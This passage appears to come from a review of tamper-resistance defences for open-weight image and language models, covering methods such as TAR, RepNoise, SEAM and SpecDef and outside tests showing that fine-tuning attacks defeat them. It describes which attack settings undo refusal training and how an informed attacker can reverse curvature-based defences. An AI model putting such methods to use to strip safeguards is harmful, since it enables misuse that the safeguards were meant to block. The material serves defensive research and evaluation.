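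| Method | Attack as simulated | Different data | Different settings | Different starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMMA | 20.0 | 6.2 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| MIMA | 20.8 | 8.2 | −5.3 | Not tested |
| CLAMP | 29.5 | 15.5 | 9.2 | 9.6 |

Every kind of difference reduced the protection. With different settings, MIMA's ratio was negative for all four groups, so its immunized models learned the styles better than ordinary models did. The drop came almost entirely from the immunized models learning more, rather than the ordinary ones learning less. CLAMP kept the most protection, and for one artist its ratio fell only from 37.2% to 31.9% with different data. The team found similar weaknesses in image classifiers, where they also tested a fourth method, from *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025), which tries to slow harmful training.

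In tests by Li, Wang and colleagues, anticipating the attack did not make immunization more effective. They immunized models with IMMA again, this time simulating a wider range of attacks by including some variation in the data. Against a change in the data of the kind they had anticipated, the average ratio was 8.8%, no better than the 9.1% without this preparation. They also matched the settings of the simulated attack exactly to those of the real one. IMMA's average was then 6.0%, compared with 6.8% when the settings differed, and CLAMP's was 14.7%, compared with 20.6%.

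Mismatch between the simulated and real attacks therefore can't be the whole problem. Some settings may be harder to defend against, and work on intrinsic dimension may explain why. For language models, a few hundred random directions are often enough to contain a good solution, and almost any few hundred will do. If the same holds for image models, a defender who makes some ways of learning a style ineffective leaves a huge number of others open. The experiments show that a high ratio under the simulated attack is poor evidence of protection after release. They don't prove that immunization must fail, since the team tried only simple ways of anticipating an attack and did not try to design a better defence.

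### The case for partial protection

Most researchers who develop these defences don't promise complete protection. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), which proposes a method for language models, says the protection may weaken when the harmful training differs a lot from the examples used in immunization, or when the attacker trains more aggressively. It still calls the method a meaningful step towards making harmful adaptation harder in practice. On this view, a defence is worth having if it stops people who would give up after one failed attempt or who never meant to bring the concept back.

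The argument is strongest when suppressed content returns by accident. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) points out that many people who fine-tune image models for harmless purposes don't know that this can happen. They aren't trying to defeat the safeguard, so it only has to survive ordinary training. UCE's results with celebrities and SHACE's with guns suggest that erasure can do so for at least some concepts. A business that adapts a model for children's book illustrations benefits from such erasure even if an expert could undo it in an afternoon.

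It is weaker for casual misuse. Two of the three differences that defeated immunization were in the data and the settings, and people introduce these without trying because they use their own pictures and their software's suggested settings. Somebody who has never heard of IMMA could get past it by chance. Once one person has succeeded, others can download the resulting adapter.

Accidental relearning also leaves it unclear who is responsible for the harm. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask whether a developer must erase a concept permanently, or whether responsibility passes to a user who unknowingly brings it back. Li, Xiong and colleagues recommend checking a model again after each adaptation, which only the person fine-tuning it can do.

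## Can training make a language model's refusals resist fine-tuning?

Training can help refusals survive weak or accidental fine-tuning, but none of the defences that outside researchers have attacked thoroughly has held. Many of these defences, like the immunization of image models, train the model against simulated attacks. Others disrupt the model's internal states for harmful text, or make harmful training ruin the whole model.

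### Self-destructing models

The idea goes back to *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022). The team wanted a released model to be no better a starting point for a harmful task than a network with random weights. They measured the advantage that a pretrained model gives an attacker as

advantage = best score starting from the pretrained model − best score starting from random weights

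where both attempts use the same number of examples and the same amount of trial and error. Suppose that with 50 examples an ordinary pretrained model reaches 80% accuracy on the harmful task and a random network reaches 65%. The advantage is 15 points. If a self-destructing model reaches only 64%, the advantage is −1, and the attacker might as well start from scratch.

Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), copies the model in each round and trains the copy on the harmful task for a few steps. It then adjusts the original weights to reduce

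error on the wanted task − average error of the copy on the harmful task

The minus sign means that the weights move towards a point from which harmful training leaves a large error.

Henderson and colleagues tried this on a very small version of BERT and a collection of professional biographies. The wanted task was to identify the person's profession, and the harmful one was to identify their gender after a program had replaced all the pronouns with "they". The simulated attacker tried 50 ways of fine-tuning the model, with various amounts of data, and did about as well as if it had started from random weights. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning during training was enough to resist attacks of up to 1,000 steps. An older method, which removes information about gender without simulating any later training, had no visible effect.

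The experiment covered one small BERT model and one harm that the developers had foreseen and had data for. A chat model is also harder to protect, because it can usually write a harmful answer already, whereas the BERT model had to learn the harmful task.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, adapted the approach to large language models. Their method, TAR (tampering attack resistance), starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training. It then minimises

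```
λ₁ × average of S(θ after a simulated attack)  +  λ₂ × H(θ)
```

Here θ is the model's weights, S measures how badly the safeguard works in the attacked copy, and H measures how much worse the model has become on harmless text. The two λs set the balance between S and H. Each simulated attack fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps.

Calculating exactly how a small change to θ would affect a copy after 64 steps of the attack takes too much computation, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift. Suppose an attack moves one weight from 2.0 to 2.3, and the safeguard would work better in the attacked copy if this weight were 0.1 lower. TAR lowers the original weight from 2.0 to 1.9, assuming the attack would still add 0.3.

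The choice of S matters a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make the attacker's error as large as possible, as MLAC does, the error shot up in the first few steps of the attack and then fell. For dangerous knowledge, they therefore had TAR maximise entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability across the possible next tokens. With four possible tokens, the entropy is 2 bits if each has a probability of 25%, and 0.24 bits if one has 97% and the others 1% each. Entropy has a maximum, so making the error explode does not improve the training objective. With this version, the simulated attacker made little progress at any of the 64 steps.

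They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Random guessing scores 25%. The table compares TAR with RMU, an earlier method for suppressing knowledge, and shows percentage accuracy averaged over 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks.

| Subject | No defence | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | RMU after attacks | Other knowledge, no defence | Other knowledge, TAR |
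|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 64.9 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 46.0 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 42.2 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

The biology average makes the defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker can use whichever attack works best. Of the 26 attacks, 18 left the model at 30% or below, but six brought it above 50%, and the best reached 68%, almost as high as the undefended model.

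TAR did much less for refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded on average 72.5% of the time against the ordinary model and 63.9% of the time against the TAR version (61.7% according to the paper's text). TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

Repeatedly simulating 64 steps of fine-tuning is slow, so other teams have looked for quicker attacks to simulate during training. Booster, from Tiansheng Huang and colleagues, simulates a single step of harmful training and looks for weights at which that step makes little difference.

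AntiDote, from Debdeep Sanyal and colleagues (2025), doesn't fine-tune a copy at all. It trains a hypernetwork, like those that write adapters for image models, to output harmful LoRA weights directly. Training alternates between two steps:

```
Adversary network:  produce the adapter that makes the model most harmful
Language model:     adjust the weights to stay safe with that adapter attached
```

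As the language model improves, the adversary network has to find new adapters, so the defence doesn't depend on a fixed list of attacks. But a LoRA adapter can make only low-rank changes. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) points out that most defences of this kind, including AntiDote, target adapters, and that few researchers have studied how well they work when an attacker trains all the weights.

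### Disrupting internal states

Representation noising (RepNoise) tries to remove what an attacker would build on. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, argue that ordinary safety training leaves the internal states that lead to harmful answers largely intact, and that fine-tuning can therefore recover them quickly. Their method minimises

error on harmless text + α × (distance of harmful states from random noise) − β × error on harmful answers

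The first term preserves the model's usefulness. The last term makes harmful answers less likely, but training could achieve that in the final layers while the earlier ones still represented the harmful text in detail. The middle term is meant to prevent this by pushing the internal states for harmful text in every layer towards the same random distribution. If the states for two different harmful texts look like draws from the same noise, later layers can't use them to distinguish the texts.

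Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at three strengths, and used a classifier to score the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning raised the ordinary model's score from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74. With RepNoise, the score stayed between 0.08 and 0.13, but it reached 0.77 when RepNoise was used without its noise term. Extra refusal training made no useful difference, with scores of 0.74 to 0.76.

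The team also set four conditions for a successful defence. It must resist attacks, preserve the model's abilities, work against harmful examples that the developer did not use, and still allow harmless fine-tuning. The last condition rules out models that nobody can train for anything.

Circuit breakers, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, redirect a model's harmful internal states instead of replacing them with noise. Training makes the new state perpendicular to the old one, so a later layer that responds to the old direction receives no signal in that direction.

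Circuit breakers work well against jailbreaks and barely affect ordinary conversation. In Tamirisa and colleagues' conversation tests, a model scored 8.0 out of 10 with circuit breakers and 8.1 without them. But after fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded against the model with circuit breakers 84.8% of the time, more often than against the model with ordinary refusal training. An internal state that points in a new direction may still hold most of its information, and further training can teach the model's later layers to use it.

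### Making harmful training destructive

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) presents a method called SEAM. An attacker can still train the model on harmful examples, but SEAM is designed to make that training destroy the model's other abilities.

Each training step moves the weights against the gradient, a list of how fast the error rises with each weight. SEAM compares the gradient for harmful examples, gₐ, with the gradient for harmless ones, g_b, and adds their cosine similarity to the training error:

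cos(gₐ, g_b) = gₐ · g_b / (|gₐ| |g_b|)

The similarity is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions, so minimising it pushes them towards opposite directions. Suppose a model has two weights and g_b = (3, 4). If gₐ = (4, 3), the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. A harmful training step of −0.1 × gₐ changes the weights by (−0.4, −0.3), which changes the error on harmless text by about 3 × (−0.4) + 4 × (−0.3) = −2.4, an improvement. If SEAM has turned gₐ into (−4, −3), the same kind of step changes the weights by (0.4, 0.3), and the error on harmless text rises by about 2.4.

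The method has two more terms, one of which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. The other makes harmful answers very unlikely before an attack starts, so an attacker needs more training steps to teach the model those answers and damages it more in the process. Minimising the cosine directly would require second derivatives for billions of weights, so Wang and colleagues estimate its slope by shifting the weights slightly and measuring how the two gradients change.

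In one test, they prepared Llama-2-7b with seven categories of harm and attacked it with examples from seven others. The table gives the harmfulness score and the average score on four general tests, both in per cent.

| Attack | No defence: harmfulness | No defence: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 51.6 | 3.8 | 50.9 |
| Weakest | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
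| Second | 78.5 | 50.2 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| Third | 79.2 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Fourth | 79.6 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| Strongest | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

After the strongest attack, the model scored close to chance on some of the tests. Harmless fine-tuning still worked about as well as before. When a fifth of the attacker's data was harmful and the rest was ordinary, harmfulness reached 76.6% without SEAM and 9.5% with it, and the model kept its abilities.

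These are strong results, but even the weakest attack in the table narrowly meets Wang and colleagues' definition of a compromised model. They require harmfulness above 10% and ability above 30%, and that attack produced 11.7% and 49.7%. Self-destruction is also a limited deterrent, because it ruins only the copy the attacker fine-tuned. The attacker can return to the intact downloaded file and try a different approach. Wang and colleagues tried several attacks designed with SEAM in mind, but left attacks that aim at one harmful task and protect the model's other abilities to future work. They did not test very large models.

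### Small changes that overturned the claims

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined RepNoise and TAR using the models their developers had released. The team included Peter Henderson, who had proposed self-destructing models. The researchers mostly used the kinds of attack the developers said their methods could resist.

The original test program for RepNoise presented the attacker's examples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three attack strengths, the most harmful of the five resulting models was almost as harmful as the undefended model. The published figures were accurate, since they fell within the range of these results, but they described only one run. If an attack works 40% of the time, someone who tries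 it five times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.6⁵).

TAR failed in the same way. Its developers had reported that two attacks failed completely and that a third raised accuracy on the biology questions to about 45%. When the team ran each attack five times, the best run always exceeded 60% accuracy. The attacks became even more reliable when the team used a standard training program instead of the developers' own, or slightly changed the training schedule.

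The scores also depended on how the questions were asked. The first TAR model that the developers released scored about 25% on the biology test, roughly what guessing would produce. When Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its whole answer, it scored over 45% without any fine-tuning. The developers had meanwhile found that they had accidentally included biology texts in the data meant to preserve the model's other abilities, and they released a second version. This version no longer had the weakness, but it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense.

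Broader tests revealed more side effects. All the figures below are percentages.

| Test | No defence | First TAR version | Second TAR version |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |

The developers had used MMLU to check how much knowledge the model retained, and its score fell by about ten points. MMLU hardly tests whether a model can still write a coherent answer, and on many other tests the TAR models produced gibberish. They also answered more harmful requests of other kinds than the original model did, so a safeguard against one danger had weakened the general refusal training.

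Neither RepNoise nor TAR removed the harmful knowledge it was meant to remove. RepNoise models answered many harmful questions again after training on 100 harmless examples, and TAR models recovered much of their biology score after training on text chosen to exclude the dangerous material. Training can't restore information that is in neither the weights nor the new data, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. TAR seems to have worked partly by making the attacker's first training steps unstable, which protects the model only if the attacker fails to stabilise training.

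According to Qi and colleagues, the first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The version published in 2025 cites their critique and claims resistance to "hundreds of steps".

### TamperBench

Each of these methods was tested with different attacks and measures of success, so their results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters against the same nine attacks. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with a published defence such as TAR or circuit breakers. Two of the attacks used only harmless training data, six used harmful data in various forms, and one altered the model's internal states without changing its weights.

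For each combination of model and attack, a program tried 40 settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful, for a total of 7,560 attempts across 21 models and nine attacks. Trying many settings matters because a defence may happen to block the usual ones but fail against others.

The harmfulness score, StrongREJECT, runs from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and more specific and convincing answers score higher. To measure ability, the team used 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. An attack counted only if the model's MMLU-Pro score fell by no more than 10% of its starting value, for example from 0.45 to 0.405. Without this cap, the search can pick models that comply with every request but are too damaged to be useful. In one case, unrestricted fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

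Even with the cap, the worst-case harmfulness score exceeded 0.74 for all 21 models. The seven- and eight-billion-parameter models without a special defence reached 0.86 to 0.90. In preliminary tests, two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, were just as vulnerable.

TAR did best among the defended models, lowering the worst case from 0.88 to about 0.76. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Of that 0.27 drop, 0.08 came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from incorrect answers.

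These two results are probably connected. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, so a model that has lost much of its ability may score lower even when it doesn't refuse. The cap doesn't correct for this, because it compares each attacked model with its own starting point. An MMLU-Pro score of 0.162 was within the cap for the TAR model but would not have been for the undefended model. Some of the 0.12 may therefore reflect lower capability rather than greater resistance.

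Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to each of three models, using the settings from the original papers. Booster and three others, including SDD, left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. SDD, like SEAM, is meant to make a model deteriorate under harmful training, but the benchmark did not include SEAM. Two more defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 0.10, and harmfulness still averaged at least 0.70 after the attacks. TAR lowered average harmfulness on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models.

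The defences did help against a much weaker attack, in which the attacker could take at most 64 training steps and only 2% of the data was harmful. For this test, the team also searched for the best defence settings. On Qwen3-8B, Booster reduced the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. On the base version of Llama-3-8B, it reduced the score only from 0.56 to 0.41. A version of TAR reduced the score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. The attacker searched for new settings after each defence was in place, so these gains don't come from defending against a single known attack.

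That limit is realistic for accidental tampering, but someone who is trying to remove the refusals can use as much harmful data and as many steps as they like. When Hossain and colleagues lifted the limit, all the scores returned to 0.82 or more, whether or not the defence used better settings.

### Thousands of steps or a few hundred?

Developers often report that these defences resist thousands or even tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues compared such claims with outside testers' results and estimated that the best defences resist several hundred steps. Hossain and colleagues cite this finding as a reason for building a common benchmark.

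Several hundred steps is a small obstacle. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that 10,000 steps on a fairly small model cost about $200, so 300 steps would cost about $6. A step on a larger model costs more, but the post notes that no rigorous study has measured how the number of steps needed changes with a model's size.

The number of fine-tuning steps is an imprecise measure of how much training a defence can withstand, because one step may use four examples or 64 and may change the weights a little or a lot. The same defence can therefore withstand 5,000 steps of one kind of training and fail after 100 of another.

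### Longer simulated attacks

In June 2026, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* proposed to close the gap by simulating longer attacks. The method, PATCHER, fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps and records δ, the total change in the weights. It then trains the original to minimise

α × E(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × E(θ)

where E is the error on safe answers, such as refusals. The first term asks the model to go on refusing after the attack has moved its weights by δ, and the second asks it to refuse as released. The paper's main tests give them equal weight, because using the first term alone could make the model incoherent.

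TAR simulates new attacks for every update of the defended model, which would be far too slow with 300-step attacks. Even one new attack for each of the 15,000 updates would take 4.5 million steps. PATCHER calculates a new δ only once every 1,000 updates, or 15 times, which takes 15 × 300 = 4,500 steps. PATCHER needed a little over twice the time of ordinary safety training.

The main tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B and an attack that fine-tuned all the weights for 2,000 steps on data in which a fifth of the examples were harmful. After the attack, the model answered 56.0% of one set of harmful requests if it had been given ordinary safety training, and 18.2% if it had been trained with PATCHER. Booster (57.4%) did no better than ordinary safety training, and TAR (91.2%) did much worse, but the team was testing its own method against these rivals and may not have found the best settings for them.

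PATCHER's advantage shrank when the attack looked less like the simulated one. When the attack used harmful examples from a different source, the model answered 71.4% of requests, compared with 76.1% after ordinary safety training. Protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. Immunized image models have the same problem. Lengthening the simulated attack from 50 to 300 steps helped a lot, but the gains shrank beyond that, so a longer simulation doesn't solve the problem.

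The paper's mathematical argument seems to explain only part of this improvement. It shows that an upper limit on the error in each training update depends partly on the difference in length between the real attack and the simulated one. But with a real attack of 2,000 steps, going from 50 to 300 simulated steps reduces that difference by only 13%, from 1,950 to 1,700. PATCHER is the most promising defence so far against training that changes all the weights, but the evidence comes from its developers, who tested it mainly on a small model.

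### How to test a claim of tamper resistance

Qi and colleagues point out that a safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A claim about a model's resistance to fine-tuning should likewise specify who is attacking, with what and for how long, and the test should cover everything within those limits. If the attacker's tools include LoRA, a defence that LoRA can break has failed, even if it withstands other attacks. In the original evaluation of TAR, only two of the 28 attacks used LoRA, so their success hardly affected the average.

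The tester also has to try hard to break the defence. That means searching for good settings for each model, repeating each attack, and reporting the worst result along with the average. It also means designing attacks based on how the defence works, since a fixed list of attacks mostly measures whether the developer anticipated that list. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports that training-free methods have also weakened defences built against fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* therefore calls resistance to fine-tuning alone an incomplete test.

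Testers should measure a defended model's ability as carefully as its harmfulness. Before any attack, they should compare the model with the undefended original on a wide range of tasks, including some that require long answers. Otherwise a developer can gain resistance by damaging the model, as TAR's mathematics scores illustrate. Testers should also check whether harmless fine-tuning still works and whether it brings the harmful behaviour back.

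Most tests measure a model only before and after an attack. Two models might both answer 80% of harmful requests after 500 steps, though one reached that level at step 20 and the other at step 400. Their final scores would be the same, even though the second model's defence is better. The testing program *TamperTest* measures safety and ability throughout fine-tuning and combines the results into a single score.

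A claim that met these standards might read: "No attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.2 while keeping 90% of the undefended model's ability, in 40 tuned attempts with LoRA and 40 with full fine-tuning, each of up to 1,000 steps." None of the defences in TamperBench could support this claim. Booster could support a narrower claim about one model, 64 steps and data that is 2% harmful, which would still be useful to a company worried about accidents.

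## Can a model be built so that fine-tuning is slow?

A developer can make a released model very hard to train without changing its answers. The most effective way found so far also blocks harmless fine-tuning, and an informed attacker can reverse it. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give the clearest theory of such defences in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They ask how many training steps an attacker needs if the defender can change the model only once, before release. The theory does not cover attackers who can afford to train a model from scratch, or to train a new one to imitate the released one.

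### Curvature and distance

Each training step moves the weights downhill on the error surface, by the slope times the learning rate. Curvature is how quickly the slope changes as the weights move, and it limits how high the learning rate can be. Take a model with one weight, x, and an error of 2x², which has a slope of 4x and a curvature of 4. Training starts at x = 1:

```
rate 0.25:   1 − 0.25 × 4 =  0      reaches the bottom in one step
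rate 0.4:    1 − 0.4 × 4  = −0.6    overshoots but gets closer
rate 0.6:    1 − 0.6 × 4  = −1.4    ends up further away, and the next step is worse
```

Training generally becomes unstable when the learning rate is above 2/L, where L is the largest curvature, so a direction with high curvature slows training in all the others. If one direction has a curvature of 10,000 and another has a curvature of 1, a safe learning rate for the first is 1/10,000. At that rate, each step covers only 0.01% of the remaining distance in the second direction, and halving that distance takes about 6,900 steps.

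Nesterov's method reduces this problem by adding momentum, so that each step partly continues the last one. On a bowl-shaped surface, the number of steps k that guarantees an error within ε of the minimum is

k ≥ √(2L × distance² / ε) − 1

where the distance is from the starting weights to the solution. With L = 50, a distance of 1 and ε = 0.01, this gives √10,000 − 1 = 99 steps. If the defender raises L 10,000-fold, to 500,000, it gives √100,000,000 − 1 = 9,999 steps, or about 100 times as many. No method that uses only slopes can offer a better guarantee, apart from constant factors. But the formula gives a number of steps that is always enough, and a particular attack may need far fewer.

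Doubling the distance would roughly double the number of steps, but a defender can do little to increase it. Pretraining has already brought the weights close to solutions for many tasks, which is also one explanation for the low intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues note that attempts to push models further from harmful solutions have not worked. A defender could also try to trap training in a poor local minimum, a dip in the surface with a high error at the bottom. Such dips are rare in large networks and very hard to find. The randomness in ordinary training can also carry the weights out of them, so the remaining option is to change the curvature.

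### Spectral deformation

The team's method, spectral deformation (SpecDef), raises curvature by making some of a model's weight matrices far more sensitive. It multiplies a matrix's largest singular values by a large number, then adds a layer next to the matrix that shrinks the same directions by the same factor. The two changes cancel, so the model's output stays the same.

A model that multiplies its input by two weights, 2 and then 3, shows the effect. The output is 6 times the input. If the weights become 20,000 and 0.0003, the output is still 6 times the input. But if a training step then adds 0.0001 to the second weight, the multiplier rises from 6 to 8 in this deformed model, compared with 6 to 6.0002 in the original.

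Rosati and colleagues prove that the largest curvature of a network is at least proportional to the largest singular value of a chosen matrix. The proportion depends on the neighbouring layers and on how well their directions line up, so the method usually changes several matrices. To choose the multiplier, a developer can find the lowest learning rate at which the model still learns and start from 1 divided by that rate. An attacker then has to choose between rates that make training unstable and rates too low for the updates to have any effect.

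Deforming ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B took under 15 seconds. On Llama-3.1-8B, even a multiplier of a billion changed the scores on four general tests by at most one percentage point.

### Results on language and image models

In the language-model tests, the researchers stopped training when the attack succeeded or when the model became twice as bad at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity. They counted the second outcome as a successful defence, since an attacker wants a model that works.

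In one test, researchers tried to restore knowledge of hazardous biology to a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had been through unlearning, which trains a model to give up particular knowledge. With a multiplier of 10,000, the model broke down in every run at all five learning rates. Training the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests was harder to block. With a multiplier of 10,000, at least one of three runs avoided breakdown at four of the five rates, while a multiplier of a million stopped every run. Small multipliers can speed up an attack, because they make the slopes steeper without making training unstable.

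GPT-OSS-20B behaved similarly when the researchers trained it with LoRA. A multiplier of 1,000 did not reliably stop training, but 10,000 made every run break down.

One experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.4 tested whether LoRA training could bring back nudity after ESD had erased it. Without further protection, about 119 of 205 pictures contained nudity after the training. With IMMA, about 62 did, and with SpecDef at a multiplier of 10,000, none did.

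Some of the image results reflect a broken model. In tests with Van Gogh's style, some attacked models produced only black pictures, which cannot resemble a Van Gogh. Protection also depended on the multiplier. With a multiplier of 10,000, the similarity gap ratio fell to about zero or below at the two lowest learning rates, which means no protection. A multiplier of a million still gave some protection at every rate tested.

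Muon, Sophia and AdaHessian, the three curvature-estimating training methods that the team tried on language models, did not defeat SpecDef when the multiplier was large enough. Such methods adjust their steps to the curvature, but they also depend on how fast the curvature changes, and SpecDef often raises that rate too.

### Earlier defences at different learning rates

Rosati and colleagues also tested nine earlier methods for unlearning or tamper resistance on eight-billion-parameter Llama models. They trained each model to answer questions about hazardous biology until it got more than 60% right or reached 510 steps. The table shows the average number of steps, with the final accuracy in brackets, for seven of the nine methods and for SpecDef. ELM, RMU, GradDiff and NPO are unlearning methods.

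| Defence | Accuracy at start | Lowest learning rate | Highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 93 (60.7%) | 10 (60.9%) |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 (60.7%) | 20 (67.1%) |
| RMU | 25.9% | 510 (55.8%) | 23 (65.1%) |
| Circuit breakers | 25.1% | 300 (59.5%) | 23 (64.3%) |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 510 (46.8%) | 33 (65.0%) |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | 510 (44.4%) | 50 (62.4%) |
| NPO | 28.2% | 510 (50.6%) | 46 (63.1%) |
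| TAR | 29.0% | 510 (30.7%) | 66 (61.8%) |
| ELM with SpecDef | 20.4% | 10 (19.5%), broke down | 10 (19.5%), broke down |

TAR looks almost impossible to undo at the lowest learning rate, but fine-tuning at the highest rate undid it in 66 steps. That is still more than six times as many steps as the undefended model needed to reach 60%, although the undefended model started much closer to that level. The two methods missing from the table, both variants of NPO, followed the same pattern.

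SpecDef did better than any of them, but it blocks all fine-tuning, which the others mostly avoid doing. It therefore fails a condition that Domenic Rosati and others set when they introduced RepNoise, which is that harmless training should still work.

### Slowing only the harmful task

*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* tries to slow harmful training while leaving other training alone. The condition number, κ, is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. For a simple bowl-shaped error surface, ordinary gradient descent satisfies

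distance² after t steps ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ × distance² at the start

The squared distance is guaranteed to fall to 1% of its starting value within 44 steps if κ = 10, and within about 4,600 if κ = 1,000. The paper calls a model immunized if it makes κ much higher for the harmful task than it would be without the model, does not raise κ for the original task, and still does the original task well.

This is possible only if the data for the two tasks vary in different ways. Suppose the harmful task has curvatures of 9 and 1 in two directions, while the harmless task has 1 and 9. Both have κ = 9. Tripling the first feature multiplies the curvature in that direction by 3² = 9. The harmful task then has curvatures of 81 and 1, so its κ rises to 81. The harmless task has 9 and 9, so its κ falls to 1. If both tasks had started with curvatures of 9 and 1, κ would have risen to 81 for both.

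With linear models, immunization succeeded for all 90 pairings of handwritten digits in which one digit was the harmful task and the other the harmless one. The effects were smaller in deep networks. When the harmful task was to recognise models of car, κ for that task rose 2.4-fold in ResNet18, an image classifier, and the network's accuracy on its original task fell from 68.2% to 62.4%. In a vision transformer, κ rose 7.9-fold and accuracy improved slightly. By the formula above, a 2.4-fold rise in κ multiplies the guaranteed number of steps by only about 2.4. The theory also assumes that the attacker trains a single linear layer on top of a frozen model, but someone who downloads the weights can train all of them.

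In November 2026, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* pointed out a gap in the argument, which is that training can still be fast when a high κ weakens the guarantee. Suppose the error is ½(10,000x² + y²), which gives a κ of 10,000, and training starts at x = 1, y = 1, where the error is 5,000.5. One step at a rate of 1/10,000 brings x to 0 and reduces the error by 99.99%, to about 0.5, because almost all of the error lay in the steep x direction.

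The paper's method, BECON, therefore also tries to place the released model on a plateau, where the slope for harmful training is small. During preparation, it measures how much one small step of harmful training would reduce the error and adjusts the weights to make that reduction smaller. In a test where a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, 23.9% of an ordinary model's answers were harmful. Most of the benefit came from the plateau, which alone lowered this to 10.4%, compared with 20.1% for raising κ alone and 3.7% for both together.

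BECON delayed the damage to Llama-2-7B when all the fine-tuning data was harmful. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after different numbers of passes through the data.

| Defence | 5 passes | 20 passes | 50 passes | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 54.9 |
| RepNoise | 13.0 | 15.7 | 43.4 | 55.8 |
| BECON | 1.0 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 52.5 |

Higher learning rates also made BECON less effective, with harmful answers rising from about 1% at the two lowest rates to about 54% at the two highest. This fits Rosati and colleagues' warning that a flat surface lets an attacker take larger steps. BECON's developers say it slows harmful fine-tuning "rather than preventing it".

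### What an informed attacker can do

Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who knows a defender has raised the curvature can lower it again without changing the model's output. The attacker has to train a larger model, but the extra work grows only linearly with the model's size. A stronger deformation adds little work, because in theory the work grows with the logarithm of the multiplier. Raising the multiplier from 1,000 to a million only doubles its logarithm.

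One test used a language model with 360 million parameters, after deforming all its layers. Undoing multipliers of 100,000, one million and ten million required a model about four, six and ten times as large, respectively. The required size rose faster than the logarithm of the multiplier, which the researchers attribute to effects that build up across the layers. In the most demanding case, training used 9.3 gigabytes of memory instead of 1.6, and each step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. Many consumer graphics cards have that much memory. A tenfold increase in size would be a much greater obstacle with a model of 20 billion parameters, but only one person has to overcome it before sharing the result.

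A second theorem explains why raising curvature in a different way would not help. It assumes that each input has a limited magnitude and that the network's fixed functions do not amplify signals or slopes much. Both assumptions are reasonable for current models. For example, pixels have a maximum value and token vectors have finite lengths. Under these assumptions, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit, and an attacker can change those too.

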